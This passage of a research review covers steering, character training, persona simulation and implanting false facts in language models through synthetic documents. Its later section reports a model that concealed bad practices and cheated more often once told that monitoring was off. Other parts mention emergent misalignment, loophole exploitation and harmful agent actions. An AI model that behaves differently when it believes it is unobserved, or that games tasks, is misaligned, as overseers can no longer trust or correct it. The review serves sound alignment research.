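where v is the persona vector and ε sets the strength. The developer removes the vector when training ends. Pushing a model towards malice to keep it from becoming malicious sounds backwards, but the vector already supplies the trait that the training examples call for, so training has less reason to build it into the weights.

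Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious replies, with and without this protection. They compared the protection with inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes this method as simpler because it only requires changing the prompt. A language model scored the fine-tuned models' replies for malice from 0 to 100. In a separate test, the researchers put all the malicious training replies in capital letters to see whether the model could still learn a harmless habit from the same data.

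| Result after fine-tuning | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice score, moderately malicious data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Malice score, intensely malicious data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Use of capital letters (%) | 99.4 | 50.8 | 54.8 |

Both methods greatly reduced malice, but they also stopped the model from fully learning to write in capitals. Stronger preventative steering lowered the malice score for the intensely malicious data to 2.8, but high strengths also blocked this harmless habit. The protection depended on the vector's direction: with a random vector of the same length, the model acquired 98 per cent as much malice as it did without protection.

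Preventative steering and inoculation prompting had similar effects on output but left the model in different internal states. After training, with the steering vector removed, the preventatively steered model's activations were 7.0 units lower along the malice direction than the original model's. They were 2.2 units higher with inoculation prompting and 5.7 units higher with no protection. The difference also mattered when the researchers continued training an already highly malicious model. Compared with unprotected training, preventative steering lowered its malice score by 61.0 points and inoculation prompting by only 0.7. The researchers had rotated among three inoculation prompts. A single fixed prompt worked better but still removed much less of an existing trait than preventative steering did.

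Grant and colleagues traced part of the effect to the training signal. Training on malicious replies pushed the activations further towards malice, but adding the vector reversed the push. When the researchers forced this part of the signal to point away from malice without adding the vector, the score after one pass through the data fell from 90.0 to 0.5. But removing this part of the signal during preventative steering raised the score only from 23.6 to 43.2, so something else must also provide protection.

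Preventative steering works better for some traits and models than others. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for making things up from 99.3 to only 86.0, and it barely changed Qwen3-4B's score at a higher strength. When Grant and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on malicious data, its malice score was 55.8 with preventative steering and 0.9 with inoculation prompting.

The result can also depend on the system prompt used for testing. With both methods, most of the remaining malice disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of GPT-4.1 trained with inoculation prompting on insecure code still showed harmful behaviour under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant".

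Another approach removes the unwanted direction during training instead of adding it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines how training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Nadaf identified a small group of directions that separated reckless from careful speakers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of harmful answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so the method may block useful learning. Three attempts to remove the broader tendency by editing the weights after training failed.

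## Training a character into the weights

Character training fine-tunes a model to have a desired manner and set of values by default, without any instructions in the context. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the aim as a "stable, base persona". This differs from preventative steering, which keeps a model from picking up unwanted traits during fine-tuning. AI companies use character training on their assistants but publish few details of how they do it.

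In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants its model Claude to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to behave safely and beneficially "across all circumstances". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also expresses concern there for Claude's "psychological security" and sense of self. The constitution plays a large part in Claude's training, but Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. Because the constitution is a statement of intent, experiments are needed to show whether such training works.

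### From a list of traits to training data

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of the method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic, a loving and a malicious one. Each character starts from a constitution of about ten handwritten first-person statements. The humorous character's constitution, for example, includes a statement that the assistant isn't afraid to tease people gently.

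The first stage, distillation, copies the character from a larger "teacher" model, GLM 4.5 Air. With the constitution in its system prompt, the teacher answers a set of questions in character. The model being trained answers the same questions with no instructions. The two replies to each question form a preference pair, with the teacher's reply marked as preferred, and direct preference optimisation trains the model on these pairs. The training examples leave out the constitution, so the model learns to reply in character without being told to.

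In the second stage, introspection, the newly trained model writes about itself. It produces 1,000 replies to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is meant to teach details of the character that the constitution doesn't mention. A Llama model with a nonchalant character, for example, said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". But the model has the constitution in its system prompt while it writes, so some of the texts mostly restate it, as when the same Llama went on to list "eight guiding principles".

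*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends writing a constitution that describes who the model is, as in "I am risk-averse", rather than one that gives it rules for particular situations. In that study, Gemma improved only after more than about two million tokens of training, and the results for Qwen were weaker.

### Asking a model to drop the act

Maiya and colleagues tested whether a trained character was any deeper than role-play. They gave the models 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They then used a classifier they had trained to recognise the 11 characters to predict which one had written each reply. If a model went back to sounding like a standard assistant, the classifier's prediction would tend to be wrong.

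Models that got their character from a system prompt often dropped it. Steering maintained the character much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but worked poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning gave the highest average scores across the models, and fine-tuning with both stages did better than distillation alone.

This shows that training had changed the models' default manner, but it isn't clear that models were always right to keep their character. One of the eight instructions asks the model to try very hard to respond neutrally, without any particular style. This is a reasonable request from the user, and a trained model that stays sarcastic is ignoring it, unlike a prompted model that complies.

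A second test avoids this problem. The original model, without any character, first answered a question. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply with that out-of-character answer in its context. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score, which combines how often its guesses are right with how many of each character's replies it finds. A perfect score is 1. The other rows show how often a language model judged the fully trained model's replies to be more coherent than those from another method.

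| Result of full character training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after "Tell me more", distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after "Tell me more", both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt (%) | 89.2 | 93.4 | 56.5 |
| More coherent than steering (%) | 78.4 | 94.4 | 82.1 |
| More coherent than distillation only (%) | 77.0 | 75.4 | 87.9 |

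The second stage clearly made the models better at resisting the manner of the text already in the context. But it also gave them more training, and Maiya and colleagues had no placebo control for the extra training, so the benefit may not depend on the model writing about itself. The coherence results have another weakness because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher and may score replies higher when they resemble its own.

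Another experiment measured which traits the models favoured. The system prompt offered two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. A judge then inferred the choice from the reply. Before training, the three models ranked about 150 traits quite differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87. Training also made models less likely to choose traits opposed to their constitution, although the constitutions describe only the desired behaviour, so the models had evidently learned something broader than the listed sentences.

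Some characters may be easier to keep than others. *Character training side effects*, which uses the same pipeline, found that a model with a loving character withstood changes to its opening prompt better than one with a malicious character.

### Rewarding a simulated person for staying in character

Developers also use language models to simulate people, such as students for testing a tutoring system. These characters often conflict with the cheerful helpfulness that chat models learn in training, so a simulated patient with depression may seem cured after a few turns. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to stay in character as a therapy patient, a student or a partner in casual conversation.

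They used three measures of consistency. In each, a judge model, J, compares two pieces of text and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they aren't. Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the simulator's T lines, r_t, with the description of its persona, P:

C_prompt = (1/T) Σ_t J(P, r_t)

If eight of ten lines fit the description, the score is 0.8. Line-to-line consistency compares each line with all the earlier ones, and a single conflict is enough to give that line a zero:

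C_line = [1/(T−1)] Σ_{t≥2} min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)

Question-and-answer consistency uses K questions about the persona. The judge compares the answer that follows from the description, a_k, with the answer that follows from the conversation up to turn t, â_{t,k}:

C_QA = [1/(TK)] Σ_t Σ_k J(a_k, â_{t,k})

When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model simulated a person in casual conversation, it rarely contradicted itself, scoring 0.992 for line-to-line consistency. But many of its lines didn't fit the person it was supposed to be, and it scored only 0.619 for prompt-to-line consistency. In longer conversations, some models' line-to-line scores rose as their prompt-to-line scores fell, probably because lines that had drifted from the persona agreed with one another.

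Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used the prompt-to-line measure as the reward. The simulator talks to a fixed partner, such as a model playing a therapist, and the judge scores each of the simulator's lines. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, then makes high-scoring lines more likely. The table compares PPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same collection of dialogues, and with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on lines labelled good or bad.

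| Prompt-to-line consistency | Casual conversation | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.657 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.561 |
| KTO | 0.968 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
| PPO | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.904 |

In casual conversation, supervised fine-tuning did as well as PPO. The training dialogues came partly from Gemma and Mistral models that were already quite consistent at this task, so imitating them may have been enough. PPO was much better for students and patients, and its advantage lasted in long conversations. At 60 turns, the PPO patient scored 0.877, down from 0.953 in ten-turn conversations, while the original model scored 0.571.

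These scores come from the same measure and judge that supplied the reward, so the simulator may have learned to produce whatever this judge scores highly. Abdulhai and colleagues checked the judge against people before training. According to their tables, it agreed with human raters 80 per cent of the time on average, while the raters agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. They report scores after training only for the measure they trained on, so we don't know whether the other two improved. The test conversations also reused existing personas, so they don't show how well the simulator would play new ones.

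Treating every departure from a description as an error can penalise justified changes. One simulated patient, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from the therapist, he admits he is afraid that he isn't the man he thought he was. The judge marked this line as inconsistent with the persona, although getting a guarded person to open up is a normal aim of therapy. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do this. *TRACER* (2026) may help because its reward compares the course of a whole simulated conversation with that of a real person's, so a simulated user can change when real users do.

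### Showing each model which lines are its own

Simulated conversations can also go wrong because a model loses track of which speaker it is. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) addresses this without changing any weights. One model plays a client with a problem, and another plays the person who responds. The usual approach gives the client model a standard transcript with role labels. *SPASM* instead stores each line with its speaker's name. It then prepares a separate copy of the transcript for each model, keeping the words and their order but labeling that model's own lines SELF and the other model's lines PARTNER.

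Luo and Laban tested this on nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. They looked for echoing, where a model abandons its role and starts to talk like its partner, as when a client begins to give advice. Human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 per cent of conversations with the usual transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none with the new labels. A judge model still flagged 3 to 24 per cent of the conversations with the new labels, but the annotators rejected all of those cases. The method probably helps less in ordinary chat, where the "user" and "assistant" labels already mark which lines are the model's own.

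The labels also reduced drift, but by much less. Luo and Laban asked the client about its worries, emotions and motives before and during the conversation. They turned each answer into a vector, E, that represents its meaning, and calculated

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(first answer), E(answer at turn t))

The largest average reduction was 0.042, for GPT-4o-mini's answers about its emotions. DeepSeek's answers about its motives showed no reliable change.

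### A personality that exists only in questionnaires

Asking a model about its character, as Luo and Laban did, may reveal little about how it will act. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models standard questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion. They then tested behaviour, including how much risk the models took in a card game and whether the models changed their answers to moral dilemmas when a user disagreed.

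In a separate comparison with base models, the training that turns a model into an assistant made questionnaire answers much steadier, but the answers barely predicted what the models did. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction that studies of people would suggest, which is about what would be expected by chance.

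Models prompted to be agreeable likewise described themselves as far more agreeable but behaved much as before. Han and colleagues tested how well a model's scores on different measures predicted whether it had received such a prompt. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong predictor, with regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 across three styles of prompt. Sycophancy, which should rise with agreeableness, was a weak one, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32.

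Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires. Big Five traits only weakly predict specific actions even in people, and a model could behave consistently without following human patterns. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 11 models, asked about specific intentions instead, such as how carefully the model meant to play the card game. The Big Five still did not predict behaviour, but when the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, about as high as in people.

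A model can read its earlier answers in the same conversation and act to match them. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a separate conversation, the link between self-description and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. It survived for behaviour that depended less on the immediate prompt, such as the models' biased associations between social groups and words like "good" or "bad". Giving the models a persona made their self-descriptions steadier from one conversation to the next, but it didn't make their behaviour match those descriptions.

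The gap appears in simulated people too. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) tested models playing students with different ADHD profiles. The models kept describing their assigned persona correctly when asked directly, but they expressed it less and less in unscripted conversation. A tutor who practised on such a student would therefore see less of the assigned profile as the conversation went on.

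### Which results go beyond self-description

Han and colleagues tested prompts and ordinary assistant training, not character training, so their results don't refute Maiya and colleagues'. The "Tell me more" test also avoids the main objection, because it scores replies to ordinary questions rather than the model's descriptions of itself. But it relies on a classifier that recognises writing style, and a model can sound loving while giving careless advice. The experiment on preferred traits has the same limitation.

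Abdulhai and colleagues' scores also come from what the simulator says in conversation. This is reasonable for a patient in therapy, where talk is most of the relevant behaviour. It is less convincing for a student, who might say that lectures don't work for them and then learn well from one. In *SPASM*, the drift scores are based entirely on self-description, while the echoing rates come from people who read the dialogues.

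The best evidence that *Open Character Training* changed more than tone comes from its malicious character, whose constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice. After this training, Llama chose more wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, lowering its score from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent. Its scores on two tests of common sense fell by only about four points, and Qwen's MMLU score barely changed. However, the teacher's examples included subtly wrong answers, so Llama may have learned to give these without acquiring any general malice.

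Well-meaning characters can also affect accuracy. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 per cent with the loving character, and almost as far with a character devoted to human flourishing. Maiya and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the malicious character noticeably reduced the models' abilities.

Other researchers now measure character through behaviour from the start. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) looks for stable traits in records of what agents do across many tasks. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) identified features in models' activations that correspond to opposite ends of personality traits. Changing these features altered how models handled social tasks, so a representation of personality can influence more than questionnaire answers. This doesn't show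 that character training works by changing such features.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests character training on choices that are easy to check. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on constitutions containing preferences for certain cheeses or for American options. The trained models learned to make these choices and, when asked why, gave the reasons they had been trained on. They were also less likely to exploit loopholes in tasks to get a high score. In a test of harmful agent actions, however, two of the three trained models took such actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third took them about as often. Developers who want a character to make an agent safer therefore have to test for harmful actions directly, even if the model's choices and explanations match the constitution.

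## Implanting facts by fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Fine-tuning can also make a model treat a claim about the world as true. A claim is easier to test than a character, because researchers can work out what else would follow from it. If bakers normally baked cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C), then recipes, oven software and bakery repair bills would be different. A model that had only learned to repeat "450°F" would miss most of these consequences.

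In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving a model a false fact: a system prompt, a direct edit to the network's weights, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. They wanted to measure belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. "Belief" is shorthand here for a pattern of answers and activations.

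### From an invented world to a trained model

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of generated texts that all treat a claim as true. It starts with a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. In one example about baking cakes, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The description includes supporting reasons and consequences because a bare claim leaves too much open. For instance, someone writing about a world where gravity followed an inverse cube law would need to know whether a year was still the same length.

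Another language model then lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for each type, and writes the documents. A recent version, described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), uses 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type. This makes 33,000 ideas, each of which leads to between one and ten documents. Slocum and colleagues added a step in which the model criticises and revises each document. They used 40,000 documents per fact, or about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate.

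The model is already a chat model, but it trains on these documents as it did on web pages in pretraining, by predicting each next token. If it trained only on documents about cakes, it would start to mention cakes in unrelated conversations. The researchers therefore mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. The model learns to mention cakes after the tag and does so much less often without it.

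*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how fine-tuning on synthetic documents biases a model's activations towards the implanted subject. Using fewer documents or more unrelated text reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, and also affects how strongly the model holds the false fact.

### The tests of depth

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Nine were "egregious" falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge, including the cake fact and inverse-cube gravity. Five were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Five were about events before the model's knowledge cutoff, such as a 2022 vote in which Kansas supposedly removed abortion protections from its constitution. The last five were about events after the cutoff, about which the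 model had no contrary information.

For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each fact and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer that links a subject to an object and changes the weights there. For example, the edit is meant to make "the optimal temperature for cake baking" lead to 450°F. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so the researchers broke each universe context into separate claims.

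The first group of tests checked whether the model used the fact without being asked about it. In the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The second group challenged the fact. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The third group used linear probes. The fact counted as implanted only if a standard truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false.

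| Test | System prompt | Direct editing | Document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Used most facts, except egregious ones | Mostly failed | Used most facts, except egregious ones |
| Indirect questions and estimates | Used the facts | Mostly failed | Used the facts |
| Warning that it had learned something false | Belief fell sharply | Failed | Belief fell slightly |
| Debate with another model | Often gave way | Failed | Held, except for some egregious facts |
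| Standard truth probe | Most facts looked true | Poor | Most facts looked true |
| Stricter probe, described below | Detected the false facts | Detected the false facts | Missed the most plausible ones |

Direct editing often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others. The system prompt did about as well as document training until the researchers applied pressure. When they warned both models about false training and asked about the Kansas vote, the prompted model correctly answered that the amendment had failed, while the document-trained model still said it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent.

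This comparison partly measures where the information is stored. A prompted model has the false claim in its context and the true one in its weights, so when it is instructed to ignore what it was taught, it can disregard the context and use the true claim. A document-trained model has no false text in its context to ignore. The warning test therefore shows that document training changed which claim the model uses by default, but not that the model examined the false claim and found it convincing.

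More reasoning didn't help the model find the error either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently weakened the false beliefs, and the model changed its position during reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but after nearly 1,000 tokens it still recommended 450°F. They suggest that training for reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they already believe.

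The debates were less demanding than they sound. In the published debate with the document-trained model about Kansas, the opponent argues that a narrow win could not have such quick legal effects, but never mentions that the amendment failed. Direct evidence was much more effective, and belief in the false facts fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true ones. But a search result that supported a false fact increased the original model's belief in it by about as much, so models seem to give great weight to any authoritative document in their context. An agent may therefore stop believing an implanted fact after its first web search. This wouldn't show that the belief was shallow, because the evidence would justify revising it.

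### Which facts stayed shallow

The egregious facts were the least stable. A model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Models also tended to reject egregious facts when shown the true and false accounts side by side. The cake fact is also egregious, so Qwen's defence of 450°F is not typical of how models respond to such facts.

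Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which facts fine-tuning would implant successfully. Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answers. That probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most of their measures. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility worked less well.

Beliefs usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but egregious ones kept getting stronger up to 40,000. For a false claim about a programming comment, repeating documents worked less well than adding new ones. The researchers trained a model on the claim once with 40,000 different documents and once with 2,000 documents, repeated so that the total amount of training was the same. The model answered direct questions falsely 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in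 the second. For more plausible facts, the smaller collection worked just as well.

### What made the documents work

The researchers tested which features of the documents mattered by starting with a set that contradicted the universe context in places, stated the fact vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Rewriting the documents to agree with the universe context and state the fact directly strengthened the model's belief considerably, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

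The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the results were the same. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the model's belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the effect may have nothing to do with authority.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, a model trained on paraphrases of the universe context answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it did much worse on tasks where the fact was only indirectly relevant. A developer who asked only direct questions would not have noticed that the paraphrases had produced surface compliance.

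The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious facts but barely affected belief in the others, although the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked.

An instruction to pretend was more effective. The model trained on chats whose system prompt said the facts were false and told it to act as though they were true. When the researchers removed the prompt, the false beliefs were gone. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The model may also have learned to give the false answers only when that prompt was present, which is how inoculation prompting is supposed to work. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened the beliefs but did not prevent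 them.

The pretending experiment raises the question of whether document-trained models are also playing a role. Slocum and colleagues tested this with questions where a false answer would cause real harm, assuming a model would drop the pretence to prevent that harm. A model told to pretend gave far fewer false answers to these questions than a document-trained model did, at least for the subtle facts and the events before the cutoff. This is some of their best evidence against pretence, but it depends on the model recognizing the harm.

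### What a truth probe can establish

The standard truth probe labelled most of the prompted facts as true, even though the prompted models stopped affirming those facts under pressure. Passing the probe therefore doesn't show that a belief is stable. The probe may detect what the model is treating as true in the current context, which a system prompt can change as easily as training can. When the researchers added the warning about false training and ran the probe again, its results shifted further toward false for the prompted facts than for the document-trained ones, which matched the pattern in the models' answers.

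The stricter test is whether anything in the activations still separates implanted falsehoods from the truth. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which it had received no extra training. They trained a probe to tell true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could succeed by recognising anything that came from synthetic documents.

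With document training, the probe missed all five of the false events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. It detected most of the rest. In their summary, Slocum and colleagues treat accurate detection as a sign that the model's representations still "know" which facts are false, but they are more cautious in the paper. When they broke a similar probe down into recognisable features, some responded to conspiracy theories or impossible "what if" questions, as one would expect, but others responded to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been detecting their style.

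A probe's failure to detect implanted facts doesn't prove that the model believes them either. The result covers only ten plausible facts in one small model, and it rules out only a single direction that works across many subjects. The model could still store the difference in some other form, so the behavioural tests remain necessary.

### When behaviour and activations disagree

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) later applied the same tests to role-play in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested beliefs that those figures would have held but that are now known to be false. They challenged each claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" and asked questions whose answers depended on it. They also measured how far training moved false statements along a truth probe's scale, where 0 is the average for false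 statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Defended when challenged (%) | Used in later reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The third row comes from a model whose narrow training on bad examples made it misbehave more widely. The row also uses different statements, with the probe shift measured on denials and endorsements of historical atrocities, so the comparison with the other rows is rough. Still, character training made the model defend its claims about as often as the misaligned model did, with less than half the probe shift. A model can therefore use and defend a claim without representing it much more like a true statement than it did before training.

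During the tests, the models in the first two rows kept a system prompt describing their character, so a model that defended an outdated theory may only have been playing that character. The probe result gives some support to this reading. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe might track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. If so, the small shift is weaker evidence about belief than it seems.

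### From a fact to a value or a rule

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and say that values and connected systems of belief may behave differently. A truth probe can't directly test a rule such as "answer in French", because an instruction is neither true nor false. A probe could test whether the model represents "I answer in French" as true, but a model can have accurate information about a rule and still fail to act on it. The StateWise models, for example, followed rules that they had correctly recorded as cancelled. The behavioural tests also work for rules, but the challenge has to come from someone without the authority to change the rule.

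A fact can change what a model does if the model already has a goal that the fact bears on. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) told Kimi K2.6 to put sales above everything else, but only when it was confident that nobody was watching. A memo then said that monitoring was switched off. At first the model doubted the memo and hid the company's bad practices from customers in only 11 per cent of conversations. After training on documents that made the memo credible, it did so in 90 per cent. Without the memo, the trained model behaved almost as it had before training.

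The models learned a fact from the training and were given their goal in the prompt, but the training sometimes had other effects. In a coding test, the same model's rate of cheating rose from 3 to 32 per cent even when it was told that monitoring was active. Document training also often damaged the models' reasoning, and Haroen and colleagues had to add another training step to limit this.

Implanted facts may change a model's behaviour less when it has no matching goal. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, gig work and unnecessary medical treatment. The training changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not their behaviour on practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or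 conservative views did change behaviour on a practical task, a test of gender bias. The two experiments used different subjects and tasks, so the training format may not explain the difference. But the result fits the idea that learning about farm conditions gives a model no reason to act differently unless it already cares about them.

Beliefs about the self may be closer to values. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions in each training set all reflected one of six beliefs, such as being incapable or being lovable. The models then answered a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, one for each belief. On kinds of question not covered in training, such as how to cope with a problem, they chose the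 reply that matched the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, up from 16.7 per cent.

The effect also reached tasks unrelated to feelings. When asked factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on the belief that they are incapable said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Training on emotionally neutral replies did not produce the shift in the questionnaire, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain that shift.

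The format of the examples made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B chose the trained belief 22.0 percentage points more often after training on the reactions as its own replies, but only 11.2 points more often after training on the same sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet. For ordinary facts, Slocum and colleagues found that chats worked as well as documents if the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Developers who want a model to keep a rule may therefore do better to train it on examples of it following the rule than on documents about the rule, though none of these experiments compared the two for the same rule.

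## Training a model to ignore misleading cues

A model can answer a plain question correctly but switch when the user mentions a preference for another answer. Training it to ignore such cues aims to make it give the same answer to the clean prompt and to the wrapped prompt, which adds a wrong suggestion or other misleading text. The model already answers the clean prompt well, so it has no new claim to learn, whereas document training tries to put one into the weights.

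Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. BCT fine-tunes a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it did to the same prompt without the cue. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cut the effect of wrong suggestions by 86 per cent on new tasks and the effect of eight other kinds of misleading cue by an average of 37 per cent. Control training on the model's own answers to prompts without cues alone cut these effects by 28 and 12 per cent.

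*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) then compared BCT with a new method that works on activations.

### One sum, two training targets

In an example from Irpan and colleagues, the clean prompt is "What is 2+2?" and the wrapped prompt is "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?" BCT first gives the model the clean prompt and records its answer, "4". It then trains the model to produce that answer after the wrapped prompt, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

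L_BCT = −(1/n) Σ_i ln π_θ(y_i | p_wrapped, y_1 … y_{i−1})

The recorded answer consists of the tokens y_1 to y_n, and p_wrapped is the wrapped prompt. π_θ is the probability that the model, with its current weights θ, assigns to each answer token given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to answer "4".

Consistency training doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, which saves the cost of labeling, but it can also reinforce the model's own mistakes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines its effect on models that are already sycophantic.

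Activation consistency training (ACT) uses the same two prompts but no answer. The original model reads the clean prompt while software records its residual stream at every layer. The model in training reads the wrapped prompt, and the loss measures how far its activations are from the recorded ones:

L_ACT = E_{t,l} [ ‖h_{θ,t,l}(p_wrapped) − sg(h_{θ₀,t,l}(p_clean))‖² ]

Here h_{θ,t,l}(p) is the residual-stream vector at token t and layer l when a model with weights θ processes prompt p, and θ₀ are the original weights. The double bars with the exponent sum the squared differences between the two vectors' entries, and E averages the result over tokens and layers. The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps the clean activations fixed as the target during training. If a toy network has activations of (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (2, 3) on the wrapped one, the squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5.

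ACT compares only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, which in this example are "What is 2+2?" and the markers that close the prompt. These tokens are identical, but their activations differ because they depend on earlier text, which in the wrapped prompt includes the sentence about the expert. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at every position, but training became unstable. When the misleading text comes last, the shared ending may be a single closing marker, which leaves ACT very little to train on.

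Before training, the researchers used patching to check whether matching activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions with a wrong suggestion and replaced its activations at every layer with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without patching. When they patched only layer 20, it avoided the suggested answer 65 per cent of the time.

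Patching every layer is close to giving the model the clean prompt, so the 86 per cent is best read as a rough ceiling for ACT. After ACT training, the same model avoided the suggested answer only 64 per cent of the time.

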